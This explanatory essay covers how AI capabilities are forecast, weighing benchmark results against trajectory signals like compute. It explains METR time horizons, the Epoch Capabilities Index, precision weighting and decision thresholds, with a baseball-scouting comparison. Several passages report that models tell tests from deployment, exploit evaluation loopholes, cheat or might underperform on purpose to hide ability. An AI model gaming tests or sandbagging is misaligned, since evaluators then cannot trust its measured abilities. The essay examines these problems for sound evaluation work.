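# Forecasting AI capabilities: signals of potential versus measured performance

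## Two ways to judge what an AI system could do

A capability assessment is a judgement, usually made before release, of whether an AI model has or will soon have a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR carry out these assessments. Assessors use two kinds of evidence. Measured performance is a model's scores on tests already run. A trajectory signal is evidence about where a model or its developer is heading, such as the computing power behind the model, the team that built it or the trend it belongs to.

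Measured performance and signals of potential can support different decisions. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can exploit some software flaws, but not enough to reach the company's capability threshold, the level of ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. Based on the test results, the company can release the model with its existing protections. But the company has just tripled its computing power, its last four models each improved by about the same amount, and another improvement of that size would take the next model over the threshold. That model is due in five months, while the stronger safeguards have a lead time of eight months, meaning they would take that long to put in place once someone recognised the need. If the trend holds, waiting for the next model's test results would leave the company with a dangerous model and no adequate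 safeguards, but if the company acts now and the trend breaks, it will have built safeguards that nobody needed yet.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report also describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although no test score had shown that they would.

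### Tests and signals

The cheapest way to compare models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach saturation, becoming too easy to tell strong models apart, within years or even months of their introduction. Agent tasks are closer to real work. The evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field like virology or network security try to get harmful help from a model and judge how good that help is. An uplift trial measures a model's effect on people by randomly assigning participants to work with or without it and comparing how far the two groups get. These trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring harm.

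All these results depend on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance in a test. The same model can fail a task with a bare prompt and pass it with good tools and more attempts. For this reason, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring performance, including test conditions and reporting. It also judged that existing benchmarks for risk-relevant abilities were inadequate.

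Training compute is the easiest trajectory signal to quantify. It is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders can often estimate training compute without access to the model, which is one reason some laws base duties on it. Effective compute adjusts this number for better methods. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, a model trained that way counts as having used three times as many operations as it actually did.

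A scaling law turns such quantities into a prediction. It is a fitted formula relating a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute, often *error = E + a·C*<sup>−b</sup>, where *C* is compute, *E* is the error that remains however much compute is used, and *a* and *b* are estimated from models already trained. Time trends are cruder because they plot scores against release dates and leave out the causes. The developer's identity is also a signal because it reflects things outsiders rarely see, such as data quality and staff skill. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more compute on each answer. A count of the operations in the initial training run misses these gains.

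### How the time horizon and the ECI work

People arguing about AI progress often cite two composite measures. One is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice.

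The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times it falls back on expert estimates. It then equips the model with tools, runs it six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out. One way to write the curve is:

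*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e*<sup>−β(ln h − ln t)</sup>*)*

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h·e*<sup>−1.39/β</sup>, or about an hour and twenty minutes when the 50% horizon is ten hours and *β* is 0.7.

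A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code.

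The estimate is less precise than a figure in hours and minutes suggests. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, said that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although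 both are tenfold increases.

Long tasks are the scarcest, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Its update that November added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

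The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the research group Epoch AI's single scale that combines many benchmarks. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e*<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>*)*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using Bayesian methods that also give an uncertainty range for each, and excludes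 any model with fewer than four scores in the informative middle range. Because models overlap on some benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. Low scores for specialised models matter for safety because a dangerous capability may be narrow.

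The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is calculated only from benchmark scores, not from compute, release date or developer, so it is purely a measure of performance. Plotting models' ECI scores by release date also shows a trend, which is a signal of what future models could do. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way.

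### Three questions that people run together

The question "Could this system be dangerous?" can be about hidden abilities in the current model, about its successor, or about another developer's model that no evaluator has tested. Different evidence helps answer each version of the question.

The best evidence about hidden ability comes from more and better testing of the same model, with stronger elicitation and a check on whether the model is holding back. This has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning when it assessed the model before release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also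 caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Trajectory signals help only indirectly. If a model scores far below what its compute and predecessors suggest, an evaluator has reason to look again, but the gap might just as well be due to a failed training run.

The next model can't be tested yet, so forecasts of its capabilities rely mostly on trajectory signals: planned compute, scaling laws fitted to smaller models, and the trend in scores. In the opening example, the successor was five months away. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves almost six points in that time, a little more than one doubling of the time horizon at Epoch AI's launch-time rate. That is a rough estimate for a typical successor at a leading company, and it is only weak evidence of how well the model will exploit software flaws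 in particular. The current model's score still matters because the extrapolation starts from it.

Companies hold some of the most useful evidence about the next model. METR (2025) announced that it would assess risk for each company as a whole, using capability tests, extrapolation and information requested from the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore learn where capabilities seem to be heading without seeing most of the supporting evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

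Forecasters often have to judge untested models from other developers because evaluators cannot keep up with releases. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement, skips some releases entirely and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Without test results, forecasters can use a model's compute, developer and release date, along with the scores of similar models. For leading models, this information narrows the estimate well. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale, or about four months of progress, since the frontier advanced 0.55 units a year. For models below the top, the release date alone is a poor guide. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161 and Thinking Machines' Inkling at 149, though they were released six days apart in July 2026.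 Developers' models also differ in which subjects they do well in. Several Claude models did worse than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on a benchmark of images and geography, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. Someone worried about cyberattacks would care more about the coding result.

### Scouts and statisticians

An assessor impressed by a laboratory's talent and computing power resembles a baseball scout who watches a young pitcher and sees long arms, an easy motion and room to grow. An assessor who trusts only benchmark scores resembles a statistician who looks up the pitcher's strikeouts and walks.

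The comparison mixes two contrasts, though. The first is in the information used, since the scout looks at signs of promise and the statistician looks at past performance. The second is in how they combine that information. The scout uses holistic judgement, weighing everything in the head, while the statistician uses mechanical prediction, combining information by a fixed formula. Either kind of information can be combined in either way. A club could put height, age and arm length into a formula, and a scout could read the statistics and then go with a hunch.

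AI forecasting has examples of every combination. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra describes predicting the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median guess to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line through past frontier models to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, without making a similar adjustment. People can also use judgement to assess finished performance. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

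| | Combined by judgement | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential (trajectory signals)** | Cotra raises a trend forecast of just under 20 hours to 24 | Ho and colleagues extend a straight line to 2028 |
| **Performance (test results)** | METR researchers rate evaluations that models designed | The ECI merges benchmark scores into one number |

Formulas have a practical advantage over expert judgment, whatever their inputs, because researchers can backtest them by fitting them to older data and scoring their predictions against what happened next. An expert who already knows the outcome cannot redo the forecast without being influenced by it.

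If a statistician predicts better than a scout, this may be because past performance is more informative than signs of promise, or because a formula applies its weights more consistently than a person does. Only the first reason would count against using compute and trends to judge an AI system. To tell the two apart, a study has to either give the expert and the formula the same information or apply the same kind of formula to both signs of promise and past performance.

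## How a forecast and a test result should be combined in theory

Statisticians typically combine two uncertain estimates of the same quantity by giving more weight to the one with the smaller likely error. The same rule applies to tests and forecasts, so neither automatically gets more weight. To apply the rule, an assessor first has to know how far a test score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure.

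### Regression to the mean

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a test taker's true score as the average score they would get over many repetitions of the same testing procedure. Measurement error is the gap between that average and the score on any one occasion. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between test takers. It ranges from 0, where all the variation is random error, to 1, where none of it is.

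The top scorers in any group owe their scores partly to ability and partly to luck. On a retest they keep the ability but not the luck, so on average they score lower, while the bottom scorers score higher. This is regression to the mean, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that it occurs whenever two measures correlate imperfectly. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates it with Francis Galton's example of height. Suppose parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and a correlation of 0.5. If the parents are 70.2 inches tall, one standard deviation above average, the best prediction for their children is 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above average.

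People tend not to allow for regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 108 psychology graduate students that someone had scored 140 on an IQ test and asked for a range that would probably contain the person's true IQ. Most of them (73) gave a range centred on 140, although the true figure is more likely to be lower than higher. The same paper describes flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually flew worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise did harm. But pilots who have just flown unusually well tend to do less well next time, whatever the instructor says.

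Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give a correction that Kelley published in 1947:

*estimated true score = (1 − R) × group average + R × observed score*

Here *R* is the test's reliability. If the IQ test had a reliability of 0.9 and the population averaged 100, the best estimate for the person who scored 140 would be 136.

The combined estimate depends on which group supplies the average. *Scientific Misunderstanding* objects to loose talk about regression to the mean because the same male student can be expected to gain or lose weight depending on whether he is compared with all students or only with men. Similarly, if an AI model scores 90 on some scale, its true ability is probably below 90 if all models average 70, but probably above 90 if models with similar training compute from similar developers average 98. A trajectory estimate is in effect a carefully chosen group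 average, and its usefulness depends on how well the group fits the model.

Reliability covers only random error. Lee and Harris treat a factor that shifts scores systematically as a threat to a test's validity, and such a factor hardly ever affects the reliability figure. Weak elicitation, for example, could lower a model's score by the same amount in every run, so the results would look highly consistent but would all be too low. Evaluators can also overstate reliability by repeating only part of the test procedure. Running a model many times on the same tasks shows how much its score varies between runs, but leaves out the error from the choice of tasks, which METR put at a factor of two in either direction for time horizons.

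### Weighting by precision

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Halving an estimate's standard deviation therefore quadruples its precision. Suppose a forecast made before the test is *x₁* with precision *p₁*, and the test result is *x₂* with precision *p₂*. If the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the formulas that Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives come to:

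*combined mean = (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) / (p₁ + p₂)*

*combined variance = 1 / (p₁ + p₂)*

The combined estimate lies between the forecast and the test result, closer to the more precise one. Its precision is the sum of theirs, so it is more certain than either alone. Kelley's correction is a special case in which the forecast is the group average and its variance is the variance of true ability within the group. The weight on the test score then equals the test's reliability.

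The forecast needs to be corrected before it goes into the formula, because forecasters tend to make predictions as extreme as their impressions. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a way to do this in *Intuitive Prediction*, using the example of an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies. Books of that type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough estimate of the correlation between his predictions and actual sales. The corrected forecast keeps only 60% of the difference between his prediction and the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

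Corrected forecasts almost never predict anything exceptional, even though exceptional models are the ones that worry people. Kahneman and Tversky argued that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. The possibility of an exceptional model is better reflected in the range around the forecast, which should stay wide. Under standard assumptions, a predictor with a correlation of 0.4 narrows the range of plausible outcomes by only 8% compared with knowing nothing about the individual case.

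### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer's best model has some true level of ability on a scale where 100 is the capability threshold. Its test result is 90, and a forecast from trajectory signals, already corrected for regression, is 98. The two errors are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 4.

Each variance is 16, so the two estimates get equal weight. The combined mean is 94 and the combined variance is 8, so the standard deviation is about 2.8. The threshold is 6 points from the combined mean, or 2.1 standard deviations, and a normal curve has 1.7% of its area beyond that point.

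Suppose the developer's best model is expected to improve by 1 point a month, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that rate. Any error in the rate builds up each month, so after six months the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 3 points, which adds 9 to the existing variance of 8.

| Evidence used | Estimate now | Chance of being over 100 now | Chance in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 90 | 0.6% | 21% |
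| Trajectory alone | 98 | 31% | 79% |
| Both combined | 94 | 1.7% | 50% |

The combined chance today is much closer to the test's answer than to the forecast's, even though the two have equal weights. Averaging lowers the estimate to 94, and combining the two sources also reduces the uncertainty, so little probability remains above 100. The result is sensitive to the test's precision. If the test's standard deviation were 8 instead of 4, it would get a fifth of the weight, the estimate would be 96.4 and the chance would rise to 16%.

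A single score over the threshold of 100 would probably be a false alarm. If evaluators repeated the test today with independent error, there would be an 11% chance of a score that high, but there is only a 1.7% chance that the model's true ability is over 100.

Another limitation of the formula is that the combined variance is 8 however far apart the two inputs are. Here they differ by 8 points, which is unremarkable given their errors. If the test result were 78, the gap would be 20 points, or 3.5 standard deviations, and the formula would still give an estimate of 88 with the same variance. In that case, the assessor should suspect a problem with the test, the forecast or the model's training, and find out which before averaging the two.

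*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that the right rule depends on how the two numbers are related. If they are independent evidence about the same case, it makes sense to combine them so that each sharpens the other. If only one of them applies and nobody knows which, the correct answer is the average of the two probabilities. In the example, an assessor who thinks it equally likely that the test or the forecast failed completely should average 0.6% and 31%, which gives 16%, about nine times the 1.7% from precision weighting. Smaller doubts also raise the estimate. If the assessor sees a 10% chance that the model hid its ability so well that the test is worthless, the overall probability is 90% of 1.7% plus 10% of 31%, or 4.6%.

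### When the test gives only a lower bound

Suppose the test is saturated. The model got everything right, so the result is only "at least 90". The assessor can rule out scores below 90, but the forecast gave those only about 2% of the probability. The chance that the model is over 100 rises from 31% to 32%, and the chance in six months rises from 79% to 81%. A score of exactly 90 would have cut the current chance to 1.7%. A saturated test takes as much effort as an unsaturated one but leaves the assessor relying almost entirely on the forecast. Many real tests are now saturated, as a later section describes.

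Tests of dangerous capabilities may give lower bounds even before they saturate, since a model can fail to show an ability that it has more easily than it can show one that it lacks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model on this idea. They rank tests by the level of danger that each can detect, and take the highest level that the AI system demonstrates as the estimate. Any test pitched above the system's true level fails automatically, so errors go in only one direction. A function *r* describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If *r* has the same value *k* everywhere, the chance of detecting that a system at level *y* has crossed a threshold *y\** is:

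*P(detection) = 1 − e*<sup>−k(y − y\*)</sup>

If *k* is 0.25 per point, the estimate is 4 points too low on average. A system 2 points over the threshold has a 39% chance of being detected, and one 4 points over has a 63% chance. At 1 point of progress a month, evaluators would discover the crossing four months late on average. If there are no tests above a certain level, *r* is zero there, and the estimate stays the same while the true level keeps rising. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a detection can be.

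If the error in the earlier example's test result of 90 is one-sided, with the same standard deviation of 4, combining the result with the same forecast gives an 8% chance that the model's ability is over 100, up from 1.7%. The chance is higher because a low score is weaker evidence of low ability when tests can only understate it.

### How high a probability justifies acting

Meteorologists have a simple rule for this kind of decision, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, traces to work from 1952 and 1977. Let *C* be the cost of protection and *L* the loss that protection would prevent if the event happened. Acting costs *C* for certain. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *p × L* on average. Acting is cheaper on average when

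*p > C / L*

Tammet and colleagues apply the rule to a system that must either release an answer or send it for human review. For a given chance that the answer is faulty, the decision depends only on the ratio of the cost of review to the loss from a released fault. If the chance is 30%, review is worthwhile when that ratio is 20%, but not when it is 40%.

Safeguards rarely remove the whole loss, so *L* has to be the loss they avert. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a version of the rule for partial protection that reduces to this. Suppose a model over the threshold would cause $400 million of expected harm without stronger safeguards and $200 million with them. The safeguards cost $10 million and avert $200 million, so the developer should add them once the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 5%. The combined estimate for today's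 model is 1.7%, so the safeguards would not yet be worth their cost.

The costs are hard to quantify. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) notes that the costs of policies can be political, social and psychological as well as financial, and can differ between the policymaker and the public. It suggests instead reporting the range of cost ratios for which action is justified. In the example, a 50% chance justifies any safeguard that costs less than half the loss it averts. People who disagree widely about the size of the harm might still agree on that.

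The rule also assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this condition, and expert forecasts often fail it. In studies cited by Kahneman and Tversky, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time instead of 2%. Next-day temperature forecasts were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to constant repetition and feedback. People who forecast AI capabilities get much less of either. Even a modest error in the stated uncertainty can reverse the decision. If both standard deviations in the example should have been 6 instead of 4, the chance that today's model is over the threshold would be 8%, and the developer should act after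 all.

### Why lead time matters

A decision to build safeguards affects only the period after they are ready. If they take eight months to build, the developer needs to apply the rule to the chance that its best model will be over the threshold in eight months, rather than the chance that today's model is dangerous. In the example, the chance in eight months is 66%, far above the 5% needed to justify acting, although today's 1.7% is below it.

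Suppose the developer instead waits for the current probability to reach 5%. With no new information, that happens a little over a month from now. The developer then starts work and finishes the safeguards in month nine, when there is a 71% chance that the best model is already over the threshold.

The benefit of waiting is that more test results will arrive, and some may show that the safeguards are unnecessary. If safeguards take two weeks to switch on, the developer can keep testing and switch them on just before they are needed. When safeguards take longer, the forecast also matters more relative to the test, because more of the relevant growth has yet to happen. The section on laws and safety rules covers how companies and governments set their actual trigger points.

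### Range restriction

A signal can look useless because everyone under comparison already has a lot of it. Suppose training compute correlates at 0.7 with capability across all AI models. A researcher then studies only the leading developers, all of which got there partly by having enormous amounts of compute, so that compute varies only a quarter as much within the group. The standard formula for the correlation within a selected group is:

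*r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)*

Here *r* is the correlation in the full population, and *u* is the signal's spread in the selected group divided by its spread in the full population. With *r* at 0.7 and *u* at 0.25, the correlation within the group falls to 0.24. Compute then explains about half of the variation in capability across all models but only 6% within the group, even though its effect on capability is no weaker there. A developer that dropped to a hundredth of its rivals' compute would soon fall out of the group.

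Selection can even reverse a relationship. If developers can join the leading group through either huge compute or unusually good methods, those in the group with less compute will tend to have better methods. Someone looking only at the leaders could conclude that compute is a handicap.

The same problem affects test scores. Lee and Harris note that the standard error of measurement, the typical size of a test's error in points, depends little on who takes the test. Reliability, however, depends heavily on how much the test-takers vary in ability. A test with an error of 4 points has a reliability of 0.9 among models whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 12, but only 0.5 among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 4. A benchmark that easily separates strong models from weak ones may therefore rank the top five mostly by luck. Before dismissing either kind of evidence,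 an assessor should check that the study covered the same range of models as the decision does. A weak correlation among leading models is relevant to ranking them, but it is little evidence about whether an unknown developer with a tenth of the compute could catch up.

### Double counting

An assessor might list four reasons for expecting a strong model: a large computing budget, a talented team, a strong predecessor and a steep trend in the company's past results. These reasons overlap heavily, because money buys compute and attracts staff, and the compute and staff produced the predecessor and the trend.

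Suppose each of the four signals separately gives the estimate of 98 with a standard deviation of 4. An assessor who treats them as independent and adds the test result of 90 gets a combined estimate of 96.4 and a 75% chance of being over the threshold in six months. If the four signals are really one piece of evidence in different forms, the correct probability is still 50%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the probability is 53%, so the three extra signals barely change it.

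Agreement among overlapping signals feels like strong confirmation. In an experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, people predicted students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The experimenters told them that all the tests were equally good predictors, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. People were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair, even though two uncorrelated tests carry more information.

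A subtler form of the mistake happens when two experts start from the same background rate. If each has already allowed for, say, 30% of comparable models being dangerous, multiplying their odds counts that 30% twice. Tammet and colleagues show that dividing the product by the shared starting odds once corrects this.

The errors in the forecast and the test can also be correlated. If the trend comes from earlier scores on the same benchmark, and the developer has been tuning its models to that benchmark, both estimates are too high for the same reason. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would leave the estimate at 94 but raise its standard deviation from 2.8 to 3.5, and the chance of being over the threshold today would rise from 1.7% to 4.2%. Using different benchmarks for the trend and the test would reduce the problem.

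### Trends that change after the fit

The standard deviation of 0.5 on monthly growth reflects the uncertainty in estimating the old rate from past data. It leaves out the possibility that the rate will change, for example because of a new training method or a chip shortage. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar gap in expert forecasts. Experts usually assume normal conditions without saying so. They often add that "all bets are off" if conditions change drastically, but their ranges don't include that possibility.

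AI has already had one such change, when reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who extended only the trend of non-reasoning models would have expected less than half the progress made on the ECI since then. In the invented example, doubling the growth rate to 2 points a month would raise the six-month chance from 50% to 93%.

An assessor can allow for this by giving some probability to other growth rates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth doubles and a 20% chance that it stops. The chance of crossing the threshold by six months remains 50%, because the two cancel out, but the chance of crossing by three months rises from 17% to 21%. When a model is probably still below the threshold, extra uncertainty about the trend makes an early crossing more likely, even if a slowdown is just as probable as an acceleration.

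New test results are the best protection against an outdated trend. By month three the original forecast has reached 97, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If a new test with independent error then gives 103, the combined estimate is 99.3, and the chance that the model is already over the threshold rises from 17% to 40%. If the next few results also exceed the forecast, the assessor should stop attributing the difference to chance and fit a new growth rate.

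## How scouts and statistical models have done in sport

Sport has decades of records showing how wrong forecasts and test results usually are, while AI has few. Scouts and statisticians rank the same young players, and within a few seasons anyone can check who was right.

Baseball has an especially rich public record. Its clubs send young players to the minor leagues, which rise from Rookie ball through Class A and Double-A to Triple-A, one step below the major leagues. A regular player there produces hundreds of recorded results a year, against weaker opponents than he would face in the major leagues. Like an AI model's benchmark scores, his statistics are plentiful and precise but come from easier work than the work forecasters care about.

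### How PECOTA ranks prospects

PECOTA is a forecasting system that the statistician Nate Silver built. Its score for prospects, UPSIDE, estimates how far above average a young player will be while his club still controls his contract. Baseball Prospectus, the analysis company that publishes the system, set out the procedure in 2014. PECOTA compares the prospect with every player season in its database, using past performance and attributes such as age, build and position, and keeps the 20 most similar players. It then looks at what those players did at their peak, measured in wins above replacement player (WARP), an estimate of how many more games a team wins with a player than with a readily available substitute. Only performance above the major-league average counts. In symbols:

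*UPSIDE = 2 × (w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + … + w₂₀·A₂₀)*

Here *A* is a comparable player's wins above average over his five peak years, and *w* is a weight that rises with his similarity to the prospect. Below-average performance counts as zero, because a club can leave a failed prospect in the minor leagues and lose little. Prospects who score above 100 are considered excellent, and those who score below 10 are considered marginal. Byron Buxton, then 20, led the 2014 list with 219.7. His closest comparable was Mike Trout, one of the best players of his generation.

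The 20 comparable players serve the same purpose as the group average in correcting for regression to the mean. They are matched partly on age and build, which are signs of promise, so UPSIDE is less purely a measure of performance than its reputation suggests. PECOTA had no data on injuries, character or the types of pitch a pitcher throws.

Scouts consider both potential and performance. They traditionally grade five tools (hitting for power, hitting for average, speed, arm strength and fielding range), but they also read the statistics. One scout told Silver (2012), for *The Signal and the Noise*, that collecting the stats is the first thing scouts do at a ballpark. A contest between PECOTA and a scouting list therefore compares a formula that uses mostly performance with a judgement that uses both. Silver argued that scouts should win because they have more information, unless their biases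 are strong enough to cancel its benefit.

In 2006, Nate Silver distinguished in Baseball Prospectus between a player's ceiling, the best he could plausibly become, and his upside, which allows for how likely he is to get there. Silver compared two invented prospects. The steadier one had no chance of a peak season worth 50 runs more than an average player's, but a 70% chance of one worth at least 20. The riskier one had a 5% chance of reaching 50 and only a 40% chance of reaching 20. Taking the middle of each band in Silver's table, the steadier prospect is worth about 25 runs on average and the riskier one about 18, so a club should prefer the steadier one. But only the riskier one might reach 50. Ranking AI models by average value can similarly mislead someone who wants to know whether a model could cross a capability threshold.

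### What became of PECOTA's favourites

The 2014 article also looked back at the players whom PECOTA had rated much more highly than scouting lists did. The table shows the ten highest-ranked players on PECOTA's 2006 list whom the magazine *Baseball America* had left out of its top 50, with the wins they produced over about the next seven years.

| Player | PECOTA rank | *Baseball America* rank | WARP |
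|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Pedroia | 4 | 77 | 19.5 |
| Eduardo Nunez | 11 | Unranked | 0.9 |
| Josh Barfield | 13 | Unranked | 1.0 |
| Ian Kinsler | 14 | Unranked | 26.5 |
| Corey Hart | 16 | Unranked | 15.0 |
| Yusmeiro Petit | 17 | 69 | −0.8 |
| Adam Jones | 20 | 64 | 18.5 |
| Donnie Murphy | 21 | Unranked | −0.2 |
| Mike Jacobs | 22 | Unranked | 0.7 |
| Alex Romero | 23 | Unranked | −1.5 |

Pedroia, Kinsler, Hart and Jones produced 79.5 of the ten players' 79.6 wins, and the positive and negative totals of the other six nearly cancelled out. Four good players out of ten is impressive for a group that scouts had passed over, but the table covers only PECOTA's side of the disagreement. Silver's 2006 article also listed the ten players whom *Baseball America* ranked in its top 50 and PECOTA didn't. He defined a star as someone picked for at least three All-Star Games, and estimated that a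 typical top-100 list holds perhaps 10 to 15 of them. By that standard, each group of ten included three future stars: Pedroia, Kinsler and Jones for PECOTA, and Jon Lester, Jonathan Papelbon and Carlos Gonzalez for the magazine.

PECOTA's 2007 favourites did worse. It ranked nine players far above their places on the list by Kevin Goldstein, Baseball Prospectus's own scouting writer. The nine players together produced 48.3 wins, about two-thirds of which came from Pedroia, who was still on the list, and the catcher Chris Iannetta. Alexi Casilla (ranked 7th) produced 0.2 wins, Brent Lillibridge (12th) −0.9 and Eric Patterson (13th) −0.3. All three were infielders who reached base often in the minor leagues but hit with little power.

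Early in the 2007 season, Silver wrote in Baseball Prospectus that he agreed with most of PECOTA's ratings, with a possible exception for four infielders without power: Casilla, Lillibridge, Patterson and Pedroia. The first three failed, but Pedroia turned out to be the best player on the list, and overruling the formula would have removed him as well.

Pedroia was then struggling to hit .200 for Boston, and Silver admitted that he was unimpressed by what he saw. But only 20.5% of the balls Pedroia put in play were falling for hits, compared with 31.7% over his minor-league career, and a gap like that over a few weeks is mostly luck, so there was reason to be patient. Pedroia was named the American League's Rookie of the Year that season and its Most Valuable Player the next. His long record of performance was a better guide here than his short one or the impression he made in person.

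Petit's case was the opposite. At 20 he struck out 29% of the Double-A batters he faced and walked only 4%, numbers that Silver called fantastic. Scouts were puzzled because his pitches were not especially fast. He got strikeouts through control and deception, which worked less well on major-league hitters. PECOTA's data included his strikeout rate but not his pitch speed, so it could not distinguish him from a pitcher with the same rate who threw faster. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty when two models get the same benchmark score but one got it through tuning for that benchmark.

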